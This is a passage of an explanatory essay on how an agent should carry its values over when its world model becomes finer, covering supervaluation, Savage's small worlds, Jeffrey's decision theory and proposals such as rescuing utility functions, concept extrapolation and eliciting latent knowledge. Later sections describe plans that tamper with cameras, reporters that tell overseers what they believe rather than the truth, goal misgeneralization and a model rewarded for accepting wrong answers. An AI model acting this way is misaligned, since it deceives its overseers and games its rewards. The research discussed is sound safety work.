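Counting by near-identity requires a threshold for how much overlap is enough. Near-identity also need not be transitive, because many small changes can lead from one object to another that shares no parts with it, as in the chain of approximately bisimilar states. And some candidates for a single object overlap too little to be counted as one. It may be unclear whether Fred's house includes the attached garage, but the house with the garage and the house without it are not nearly identical, so counting by near-identity would give Fred two houses.

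In *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014), Dan López de Sa prefers a solution like this to Lewis's other one, and develops Lewis's remark about triangles. If someone draws both diagonals of a square, we naturally say there are four triangles, although each diagonal also divides the square into two larger ones. Lewis takes this to mean that there are four triangles that don't overlap, and that every triangle overlaps at least one of them. Fred's candidate houses all overlap, so he has one house by the same rule.

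But the rule doesn't always give a single number. The two halves on either side of a diagonal don't overlap, and every other triangle in the square overlaps at least one of them, so the rule also implies that there are two triangles. An agent that valued the number of triangles would need a further instruction, such as to use the largest number that satisfies the rule.

### Evaluation under every acceptable map

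Lewis's other solution is that exactly one candidate is a cat, but we have never decided which, and usually don't need to. If someone says that a famous architect designed Fred's house, that may be true whether or not "house" includes the garage. Lewis uses Bas van Fraassen's method of *supervaluations*. A sentence is *super-true* if it is true however we make the undecided choices, *super-false* if it is false however we make them, and otherwise neither. Field's rule for partial denotation has the same form.

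For an agent, each way of making the choices is an acceptable coarse-graining map. Every acceptable map picks one of the 1,048,576 candidates as the cat, so "there is one cat on the mat" is super-true. "The cat includes this loose atom" is neither super-true nor super-false, because only half of the maps include the atom. If the agent values the number of cats, all the maps give the same utility, so the non-uniqueness is harmless.

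Supervaluation has the odd consequence that it is super-true that something on the mat is a cat, but not super-true of any particular candidate that it is the cat. Lewis compares this to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse. Critics also object that supervaluation assumes there is one cat by accepting only maps that find one. The agent can partly answer this objection, because maps that find a million cats make bad predictions about cat food.

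However, predictions may not always determine the number of objects. In an example from W. V. O. Quine, what looks like a mountain with two peaks turns out to have only a weak connection between them. We could call it one mountain or two, though not three. If both descriptions are acceptable, an agent that values the number of mountains has two acceptable maps that give different utilities, so the non-uniqueness is value-relevant.

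An agent can use supervaluation to compare options as well as to evaluate sentences. One option is better than another if it has higher expected utility under every acceptable map. The agent never has to compare utilities across maps. The table applies this to the agent that values the mass of its gold, with rest mass and relativistic mass as the two acceptable readings.

| Option | Utility if "mass" means rest mass | Utility if "mass" means relativistic mass |
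|---|---|---|
| A: gold at rest, with a rest mass of 10 kg | 10 | 10 |
| B: gold moving at 0.6c, with a rest mass of 9 kg | 9 | 11.25 |
| C: gold at rest, with a rest mass of 8 kg | 8 | 8 |

A and B are both better than C under either reading. A is better than B under the first reading and worse under the second, so supervaluation leaves them unranked rather than tied. If they were tied, adding 100 grams of gold to A would make it better than B. Instead, the gold raises A's utility to 10.1 under both readings, and the two remain unranked. It is super-true that one of them is better than the other, but neither "A is better" nor "B is better" is super-true.

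How many pairs of options supervaluation can rank depends on which maps are acceptable, and Lewis admits that the range of acceptable interpretations is somewhat indeterminate. Removing relativistic mass from the candidates would place A above B. Adding a map can only keep or remove existing rankings. If the agent accepted every possible map, including one that sends all microstates to the same coarse state, no option would be better than any other.

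## Values of the microstates inside one coarse state

An agent that has settled on a single coarse-graining map still has to value the microstates in each cell. The induced utility U(φ(x)) gives them all the same value, as the six-proton map makes every isotope of carbon equally good. In a reply to de Blanc, Thomas Colthurst considers this a bigger problem than finding the map. He argues that the evidence for a new model usually also suggests how it corresponds to the old one. But the correspondence doesn't show that the agent's values match the induced utility.

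### A staircase and a ramp

In Colthurst's example, an agent lives on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. Its utility function is U(x) = x, so it wants to reach the far end. It then discovers that there are really a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The map φ(x) is the integer part of x/10, so positions 30 to 39 all go to old position 3.

The induced utility is a step function. An agent at position 30 gains nothing by moving as far as 39, then gains a full unit at 40. Once it reaches 90, it has no reason to go on, although it wanted to reach the end. Colthurst compares this to aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely, and would prefer a utility that rises smoothly, such as x/10.

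The old utilities don't imply a smooth rise, though one seems right for an agent that wants to get to the end of a line. Suppose the ten old positions were the floors of a building, and the agent wanted to be as many floors up as possible. Learning that each floor has ten places to stand would give it no reason to prefer one place over another on the same floor, so the staircase-shaped utility function would be correct.

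Colthurst proposes that the average utility within each cell should equal the cell's old value. This gives ten equations for a hundred unknown utilities, which leaves a 90-dimensional family of solutions. His own utility function, x/10, isn't one of them, because its average is 0.45 too high in every cell. Over positions 30 to 39, for example, it averages 3.45 instead of 3. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere corrects this without changing any preference. The table compares the corrected ramp with three other solutions.

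| Utility function | Position 89 | Position 90 | Position 95 | Position 99 | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Any from 90 to 99 |
| Ramp, x/10 − 0.45 | 8.45 | 8.55 | 9.05 | 9.45 | 99 |
| Ramp reversed within each cell | 7.55 | 9.45 | 8.95 | 8.55 | 90 |
| All of a cell's value on the position ending in 5 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 95 |

### A prior over utility functions

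To choose among the solutions, Colthurst suggests a prior probability distribution over all utility functions. The agent adopts the function with the highest prior probability among those with the right averages. The prior might favour smooth functions, which give similar values to states that the agent can easily move between. It might also favour functions that respect the symmetries of the agent's actions, or that a short and fast program can compute. Colthurst calls such standards meta-preferences. He admits that naming them doesn't explain how to construct them, and he leaves that to the agent's designer.

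The designer would have to be quite specific, because even "smooth" has several meanings. The designer could penalize the squared difference between each step in utility and the next, in which case the ramp is the only solution with no penalty, since all its steps are equal. Penalizing the squares of the steps themselves gives a different result. The solution with the lowest penalty then flattens out near both ends of the line. Its first step, from position 0 to 1, raises utility by about 0.013 and its tenth by about 0.126, whereas every step on the ramp raises it by 0.1.

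Position 99 is the best under both solutions, but they rank some gambles differently. Suppose the agent can have position 5 for certain or flip a coin between positions 0 and 10. Under the ramp, the agent is indifferent. Under the other solution, it should flip the coin, because position 5 gives it only about 27 percent of the gain from 0 to 10.

A preference for symmetry can also lead to the wrong values. In the two-block system from the discussion of causal emergence, it would make an agent that cares only about state 1 value all four states in the block containing state 1 equally.

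One reply to Colthurst is that de Blanc's maps are stochastic, so the induced utility need not jump. For example, a map could send position 14 to old position 1 with weight 8/11 and old position 2 with weight 3/11, giving position 14 a utility of 14/11. Similar weights elsewhere would make the induced utility x/11 at every position, which ranks all prospects as x/10 does.

The reply is correct, but it only replaces a choice of values with a choice of weights. A stochastic map can produce any utilities, apart from their zero point and unit, by mixing old positions 0 and 9 in suitable proportions. De Blanc's program picks the weights that make the two models' predictions agree best, and that criterion has no particular connection with how much the agent cares about the space between two old positions.

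### Gold bars and gilded lead

Colthurst's constraint treats an old value as an equally weighted average over a cell. In practice some microstates are more likely than others, and their probabilities can depend on what the agent does.

Suppose one state of the coarse model is "a yellow bar in the vault". The bar is gold, worth 10, with probability 0.9, and gilded lead, worth 0, with probability 0.1. The coarse state is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The agent then hears of a cheaper dealer whose bars are gold only a tenth of the time. A bar from this dealer is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, but in the coarse model it is still "a yellow bar in the vault", with a value of 9.

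| | Usual dealer | Cheaper dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Price, in units of utility | 5 | 2 |
| Net value according to the coarse model | 4 | 7 |
| Actual net value | 4 | −1 |

An agent that relied on the coarse model would switch dealers and end up worse off than if it had bought nothing. The map is still accurate, since every bar is yellow. Total cholesterol raised a similar problem, but there the composition of the cell changed the coarse state's effects, and here it changes the coarse state's value. The problem may be common among agents that optimize, because they look for easy ways to bring about a coarse state, and an easy way may well produce a different mixture of microstates from the one behind the old average.

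### Savage's small worlds

Averages of this kind are present even in ordinary choices. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) describes a man, Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite enjoyments. But the convertible is fragile, and Jones will be glad he chose it only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. If illness in his family is about to cause a financial emergency, he would be better off with the cash. If he fears high inflation, he would be glad to have bought almost any durable goods.

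Owning the convertible is therefore a gamble over many possible futures. Savage imagines a *grand world*, in which a person makes a single decision about how to live, taking every uncertainty into account. A *small world* groups the states of the grand world into cells. A consequence in the small world, such as winning the convertible, is an act in the grand world, because its result depends on the grand-world state. The consequence's small-world utility is the expected utility of that act.

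Savage's seven postulates of rational preference imply that a person acts as if maximizing expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to events. If a person's choices in a small world satisfy the postulates, one can work out the probabilities and utilities from those choices. Savage calls any such small world a *pseudo-microcosm*, and calls it a *microcosm* if its probabilities and utilities also agree with the grand world's. He found that the grand world's expected utilities always work as utilities in a pseudo-microcosm, but the probabilities can differ from the grand world's.

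Suppose next year is equally likely to be dry or wet, and the convertible is worth 3 to Jones in a dry year and 1 in a wet one. One lottery ticket wins the convertible if the year is dry, and another wins it if the year is wet. The first is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the second 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An observer who treated the convertible as a prize with a fixed utility of 2 would conclude that Jones considers a dry year three times as likely as a wet one, because 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The observer would value both tickets correctly, but would mistake the convertible's higher value in a dry year for a false belief Jones holds about the weather.

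Savage's own example has infinitely many states, as his postulates require. A state of the grand world is a point (x, y) in the unit square, and all points are equally likely. The small world records only x, and the value of every prize is some multiple of a single function h(x, y). If h is x + y, the inferred probability density of x rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1, although the true density is 1 everywhere.

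A second prize can reveal the error. If a sedan is worth 2 to Jones in any weather, he is indifferent between winning it in a dry year and winning it in a wet one. This contradicts the inferred odds of three to one and violates Savage's postulate that the choice of which event to bet on should not depend on the prize.

The probabilities in a pseudo-microcosm are right if at least two prizes differ in value by the same amount whichever small-world event occurs. Savage thought that a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum would normally meet this condition, because the number drawn affects most people's lives only through the prizes. He thought the danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm was remote, but he had no practical test for telling them apart that avoided taking the grand world "much too seriously".

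An agent whose model is about to become more detailed has more reason to worry than Jones. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) consider a person whose awareness grows over time and ask when that person's limited model is an adequate small world. They derive conditions on beliefs and preferences that separate the propositions the person is aware of from the rest. The agent that buys yellow bars can't rely on such a separation, because the dealers it knows about differ in how much lead they sell.

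### Partition invariance

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the central theorem, builds these averages into its account of value. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. Each has a probability and a desirability, and the agent prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true. Take any proposition X and any partition, meaning a set of propositions E₁, E₂, … of which exactly one is true. Then, in the form that Skyrms gives,

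des(X) = prob(E₁ | X) des(X & E₁) + prob(E₂ | X) des(X & E₂) + …

Suppose that out of every ten yellow bars, six are polished gold, three are dull gold and one is polished lead. If the agent sorts them by metal, the desirability of a yellow bar is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If it sorts them by finish, the polished bars have an average value of 60/7 and the dull ones are worth 10, which gives 0.7 × 60/7 + 0.3 × 10 = 9 again. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) calls this *partition invariance*.

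Savage's formula is not partition invariant. It evaluates an act by multiplying the probability of each state by the utility of the act's consequence in that state. If the convertible has a utility of 2, the formula gives Jones's dry-year ticket a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Jeffrey's formula gives the correct value, 1.5, because it uses the desirability of winning the convertible in a dry year, which is 3. Joyce argues that Savage's formula is guaranteed to be correct only for grand-world decisions, where the act and the state together settle everything the person cares about. Since people face small-world decisions, he concludes that any reasonable theory of choice must be partition invariant. He also discusses this point in a 1999 book.

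Some theories can't meet this demand. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) examine Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an agent be more cautious than expected utility allows. One version starts with the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is then worth 0 + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9.

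If the outcomes 0 and 1 are merged into one cell, the same rule values that cell at 0 + (1/2)² = 1/4. The gamble then yields 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so it is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9, which is less than before the merger. The gamble's expected utility is 1 either way. Replacing a cell with its average therefore suits an agent that maximizes expected utility, but a more cautious agent may need the full list of microstates even when it knows what each is worth.

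Jeffrey's theory also handles the cheaper dealer correctly. The desirability of "there is a yellow bar in the vault" is 9 if the agent expects to keep buying from its usual dealer. The desirability of "there is a yellow bar in the vault, and I bought it from the cheaper dealer" is 1, which is the number the agent needs when choosing between dealers. Partition invariance guarantees that every partition gives a proposition the same desirability under a given set of probabilities, but that desirability can still change when the probabilities do.

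Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in judging an act. Jeffrey originally used the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it had performed the act. Joyce prefers the probabilities the agent has on supposing that it were to perform the act, so that an act doesn't count as better merely because it is a sign of good results. He shows that the same averaging formula works for both.

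### Values the agent never had

The averaging formula computes coarse values from fine ones. An agent in an ontological crisis needs to do the reverse, and the formula helps very little with that. Suppose the agent knows only that a yellow bar is worth 9, and then learns that nine tenths of its bars are gold and the rest are gilded lead. If g is the value of a gold bar and ℓ the value of a gilded lead bar, the agent can conclude only that 0.9g + 0.1ℓ = 9.

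| What the agent might care about | Gold | Gilded lead | Yellow bar from the usual dealer | Yellow bar from the cheaper dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| The colour yellow | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mostly gilded lead | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |

Each row satisfies Jeffrey's formula under every partition. The last row looks absurd, but only because we know what people usually want from gold.

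A second old value could determine g and ℓ if it covered the same two metals in different proportions. For example, suppose the coarse model already distinguished bars from a certain mint and valued them at 5, and half of those bars turn out to be lead. Then 0.5g + 0.5ℓ = 5, and the two equations together give g = 10 and ℓ = 0. This works only if the agent's old values were averages over the metals. If the agent simply liked one mint more than the other, the calculation would give it a preference for gold that it never had.

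Even a complete ranking of all propositions can fail to determine some of the probabilities and desirabilities. Suppose two equally likely possibilities have desirabilities of 1 and −1, which average 0. A theorem of Bolker's implies that the same preferences also fit probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 with desirabilities of 1 and −3, whose weighted average is also 0. As with Jones's convertible, a difference in value can be mistaken for a difference in probability. Joyce shows that this ambiguity disappears if the agent's judgments about which propositions are more likely are given separately and fit its preferences in the right way.

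*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey's theory to agents who refine their own values. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first see only two options, to divide it or to fight over it. After some thought, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so one way of dividing the orange is better for both than they had expected.

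London and Mohseni require that the value an agent gives an act now equal the value it expects to give that act after refining it. Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5 and is equally likely to end up with the seeds or the rind. The refined values could then be 8 for the seeds and 2 for the rind, 5 for each, or 2 for the seeds and 8 for the rind. As in Colthurst's example, the requirement fixes only the average. London and Mohseni also prove that, under broad conditions, refining one's values before acting has positive expected utility. The arborist gains by being able to tell the two divisions apart and ask for the better one.

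The theory doesn't explain where the 8 and the 2 come from. It starts with an ideal agent who has already evaluated every possible refinement, and it models a limited agent as having only the coarser part of those evaluations. London and Mohseni say they are modelling a more precise specification of commitments the agent already endorses. This is reasonable for the arborist, who was interested in propagating rare trees before finding the orange. But if an agent's values consist entirely of one number for each coarse state, it has no further commitments to specify.

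Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, doubts that even people have such values before they analyse a decision. He argues that they construct their preferences, probabilities and small worlds while analysing it. On this view, whoever works out what gilded lead is worth to the agent is partly deciding its worth, and the old value of 9 limits that decision only as far as the agent has reason to preserve it.

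## Proposals for how an agent should choose the map

Researchers have proposed several ways for an agent to choose a map when its model changes. The agent could transfer its values to whatever now plays the old concept's role, or keep evaluating the world through its original model. It could also extend its concepts in several rival ways and ask people which extension they meant, or learn the map from cases that people have labelled.

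### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, describes the first procedure in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and picturing moving particles gives nobody a warm feeling. The species could conclude that warmth doesn't exist and so nothing it valued is real, or that warmth was always disordered motion and is still worth valuing. Yudkowsky recommends the second response by default, so that if X turns out to consist of Y, we feel about Y as we felt about X.

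He admits that consistency doesn't force this choice. An agent that has lost all interest in warmth is consistent, as is one that values disordered motion, and neither wants to become the other. He addresses his argument to people who are still undecided, and appeals to their sense that it would not be sensible to end up with a utility function of zero everywhere. This is a reason to reject a map that sends every microstate to a worthless coarse state, but it doesn't help to choose among the other maps.

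A false theory makes the rescue more complicated. Suppose the species had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. When it learns that there is no caloric, it could stop valuing warmth, or it could value the real thing closest to caloric, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity. He prefers a third option, "rewind and rescue", in which the species goes back to the feelings about warmth it had before the theory and attaches those to particle motion. People can do this because they have feelings as well as theories, but an agent whose values consist of one number for each coarse state has nothing from before the theory to go back to.

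The main weakness of the proposal is that it assumes we already know what Y is. Yudkowsky recognizes that if the species had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing, it would be less obvious which low-level things should inherit the value. He treats ordinary heat as the easy case because it corresponds fairly exactly to particle motion, but even ordinary heat could mean either thermal energy or temperature. A bath of 200 kilograms of water at 30°C gives off about 130 times as much heat in cooling to a room temperature of 20°C as a 250-gram cup of tea at 80°C, yet the tea is much hotter. A species that valued warmth would have to decide which quantity it wanted to increase.

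Another of his examples also has two solutions. Some aliens have an inborn sense that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right because she knows everything, but they begin to suspect that she doesn't. They could accept commands from queens who know a lot, or they could try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. Both count as rescues, but the queens might give different orders.

### Doubts about whether human values can be translated

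In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) is less confident that a rescue will succeed. He describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model does not provide one.

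Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models divide the world into oneself, other people and inanimate matter, and they treat pain as a tag attached to a person, but physics has no such tags. These models evolved haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate values from them into physics. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would not accept an unprincipled translation, so Dai suggests that nihilism deserves more consideration. He also doubts that people have ever come through a severe ontological crisis. He doesn't count losing faith in God, because a world of people and matter is very similar to a world of people, matter and gods.

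One reader replied that the problem is severely underdetermined, not overdetermined. If the robot only has to keep collecting change in its old surroundings, a great many translations would work. This answers the fear that no translation exists, but not the complaint about arbitrariness, because the robot would still need a reason to choose one translation over the others.

### Anchoring values to the original model

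Dai also observes that in practice people hardly translate their values. They keep their everyday model and their old values, and turn to physics only when it improves a prediction. An anaesthetist may know which molecules a drug acts on, but she cares about whether the patient is in pain. A designer could make this arrangement permanent by letting an agent use any model for prediction but requiring it to assign value only through its original concepts.

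The agent would never have to write down a definition of pain in terms of particles. To compare two plans, though, it would still need a map from the microstates that its fine model predicts to the coarse states that its utility function takes as input.

Another reader of Dai's post suggested taking the map from the perception and inference that the agent already uses to produce its coarse model of the world. On this proposal, φ(x) is the coarse state that the agent's original process would settle on if the world were in microstate x. Applying the utility function to φ(x) then gives a value for any state of the world.

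De Blanc's corridor shows that the result may depend on more than the microstate. Suppose the agent still believes the corridor has four positions. If it starts at the left end and takes two steps right, it reaches the middle of the new corridor and concludes it is at old position 3. If it starts at the right end and takes two steps left, it reaches the same place but concludes it is at old position 2. In both cases it sees neither end, as it expected.

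A more serious objection is that the original process makes mistakes, and the map builds those mistakes into the agent's values. If the agent's perception mistakes a realistic waxwork for a person, then under this map the waxwork is a person. An agent that maximizes the number of happy people would have a reason to make smiling waxworks, even if its fine model correctly describes them as wax. Dai instead doubts that the everyday model will be adequate in a future where people have many copies of themselves, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries between individuals.

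### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong proposes that an agent notice when one of its concepts has shifted as the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, calls such shifts in features or concepts *model splintering*. It defines *concept extrapolation* as the ability to extend a concept safely from the context in which it was defined to a more general one.

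*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a standard example. An agent learns to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs from left to right past enemies to collect a coin. In training, the coin is always next to the wall at the right end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, trained agents could miss it and run to the end of the level. They did this less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

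Armstrong wants the agent to construct both goals and then find out which one its designers intended. In 2022, Aligned AI, the company where he worked, released a test of this ability called HappyFaces. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes how the test works.

1. The algorithm receives labelled photographs. Every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it, and every other face has the word "SAD".
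2. It also receives unlabelled photographs, in some of which the word and the expression conflict.
3. From these it must produce two classifiers, one that follows the expression and one that follows the word.
4. A person says how to label one conflicting photograph, and the answer shows which classifier to use.

The scoring covers the first three steps. The word and the expression conflict in half of the photographs used for scoring. An algorithm that gets the consistent photographs right and guesses on the rest therefore scores 0.75. Aligned AI reported a score of 0.925 when 10 percent of the unlabelled photographs were conflicting, and an average of 0.903 for proportions between 0 and 30 percent. These results are from 2022, and the test involves only two features, both plainly visible.

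One answer is enough only because the benchmark includes just two rules. The labelled photographs also fit the rules "happy if the face smiles and the word is HAPPY" and "happy if the face smiles or the word is HAPPY". If the person says that an unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" is sad, that eliminates the word rule and the "or" rule. The expression rule and the "and" rule remain, and they disagree about a smiling face with the word "SAD", so the algorithm needs a second answer. With three features that always went together, six combinations would be untested, and 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit every label.

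The algorithm can ask fewer questions if it assumes that simple rules are more likely, but Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, attribute goal misgeneralization to systems choosing the simplest goal compatible with their data. They report that their agent, ACE, solves the CoinRun problem, which they describe as a simplified example.

A commenter on the HappyFaces announcement asked how the organizers would stop people from cropping the photographs so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. Someone replied that cropping would be cheating, because it would use the contestants' own knowledge of which features matter. An agent in an ontological crisis has no such knowledge, so it must decide for itself which of the many differences between two microstates are worth asking about.

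*Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 post that restates the programme, explains why this is harder for values than for facts. An agent that only wants to predict the world can drop the concept "human" when it stops being useful, and can test the replacement against observations. An agent with human values has to keep something in the role of "human" even when the concept no longer helps with prediction, and no observation shows whether it has chosen correctly.

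The post also illustrates how much depends on the choice of features. In an old story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. The post reports an informal trial in which a current language model, Claude Fable 5, was given the scene without the word "chicken". Diogenes instead held a small, pale fellow by the neck and argued that he was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human. Many people might well have given the same answer, but the trial shows that a person who answers an agent's question is judging the agent's description of the case, which may leave out the feature that matters.

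### Learning the map from labelled cases

The fourth proposal is to train a system to do the translation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. People use it to search for plans whose predicted results look good. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model's internal state may still represent the tampering. The problem is to train a *reporter*, a system that reads this internal state and answers questions about the world in human terms. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and says that this is closely related to ontology identification.

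Training requires questions whose answers people know, and two kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. A *direct translator* reports what the model's internal state represents. A *human simulator* reports what a person with access to the cameras would believe. They disagree only when people would be fooled. If the training data include such cases, people will label them wrongly, and the human simulator will fit those labels better. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, in a simpler setting, that even correct labels give a system no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they already believe.

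Some methods avoid human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to search for labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another. On a task where people were right only 60 percent of the time, this method reached 80 percent, as high as training on correct labels. But it did no better than guessing when the target was an invented preference for poems that mention the sun and the model was told only to judge which poem was better. The method can recover a concept the model already uses, but not discover what a particular person values.

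When several concepts fit, these methods tend to find the most prominent one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested label-free methods and methods that learn from easy, labelled questions. In one experiment, a model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two candidates, after a character had agreed with one of them at random. Adding the character lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while adding extra punctuation to one solution instead usually changed it by less than 5. In another experiment, the methods had to judge whether political statements were accurate. The answers of all but one type of method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

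Combining several predictors, or the two kinds of method, sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

Another approach is to tell the system how reliable each label is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, so accepting a mistake sometimes earned more points. Each prompt included the evaluator's level of suggestibility. After training, the researchers set this level to zero, which the model had never seen. It then accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model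 trained without the suggestibility information.

This suggests that a system can sometimes extrapolate from flawed evaluators to an ideal one. But three of the nine training runs failed, and the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. The experiment also depended on accurate labels. If the people who run the cameras don't know which plans would fool them, they can't label their own judgments as unreliable.

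Other researchers train probes on a language model's activations to look for a difference between the two reporters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares a probe for whether a statement is true with one for whether people in a certain era believed it. The two probes' directions are almost perpendicular, so the model seems to represent truth separately from what those people believed. This is encouraging because nobody could select the direct translator if the model didn't distinguish the two. According to the paper, however, the truth probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds.

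Such probes are difficult to test on the questions that matter most. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can recover a model's usual belief while it plays a character who contradicts it. The researchers discarded every question that the model normally got wrong, to make sure it had the knowledge they were looking for. This is sensible, but it limits the test to facts that people can check, where the direct translator and a well-informed human simulator would agree.

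### Gold in a vault

The four proposals give different results in a simple case. Suppose an agent values having a gold bar in a vault, and its coarse model has two states, "bar" and "no bar". It has always used a camera to judge which state the vault is in. Its new fine model represents the metal and the camera picture separately. The bar and its picture have always been present or absent together. Now a thief may take the bar and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens, or the camera may break while the bar stays where it is.

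As with the photographs of faces, four rules fit the past cases. The agent could value the metal, the picture, both together, or either one. The table shows what each proposal implies.

| Proposal | Information it needs | Photograph but no bar | Bar but no picture | One map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the old value | What else the coarse model predicts about bars | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Yes, if those predictions go beyond the picture |
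| Anchor to the original model | How the agent originally judged the vault | Worth 1 | Worth 0 | Yes, but probably the wrong one |
| Extrapolate and ask | The relevant features, and answers from someone who knows about both | Depends on the first answer | Depends on the second answer | Yes, after two answers |
| Learn from labels | Labels from people who have looked inside the vault | Depends on the labels | Depends on the labels | No, if everyone relied on the camera |

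The rescue works if the old coarse model also predicted that the owner could sell the bar. A buyer will pay for the metal whether or not the camera works, but won't pay for a photograph, so only the metal fills the bar's role in that model. If the model had predicted only how the bar looks on the camera, the picture would fully fill that role.

Asking people and learning from labels both work if somebody opens the vault. Armstrong's agent chooses which cases to ask about, whereas a reporter learns from whatever cases people have already labelled. If the agent shows people only the camera picture, they will say that the bar is there, and their answers will lead the agent to value the picture.

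Suppose that every bar so far was pure gold and that the next one is 18-carat, which is three quarters gold by weight. It looks much the same on the camera but sells for less. The rescue gives no clear answer, because the bar only partly fills the old role, while an agent anchored to the camera will count it in full. The other two proposals depend on what people say, and the owner of the vault may never have thought about alloys. If the owner already has a preference, the agent can learn it by asking. Otherwise the owner has to form one to answer, and the answer may depend on whether the agent describes the bar as "mostly gold" or "a quarter other metals".
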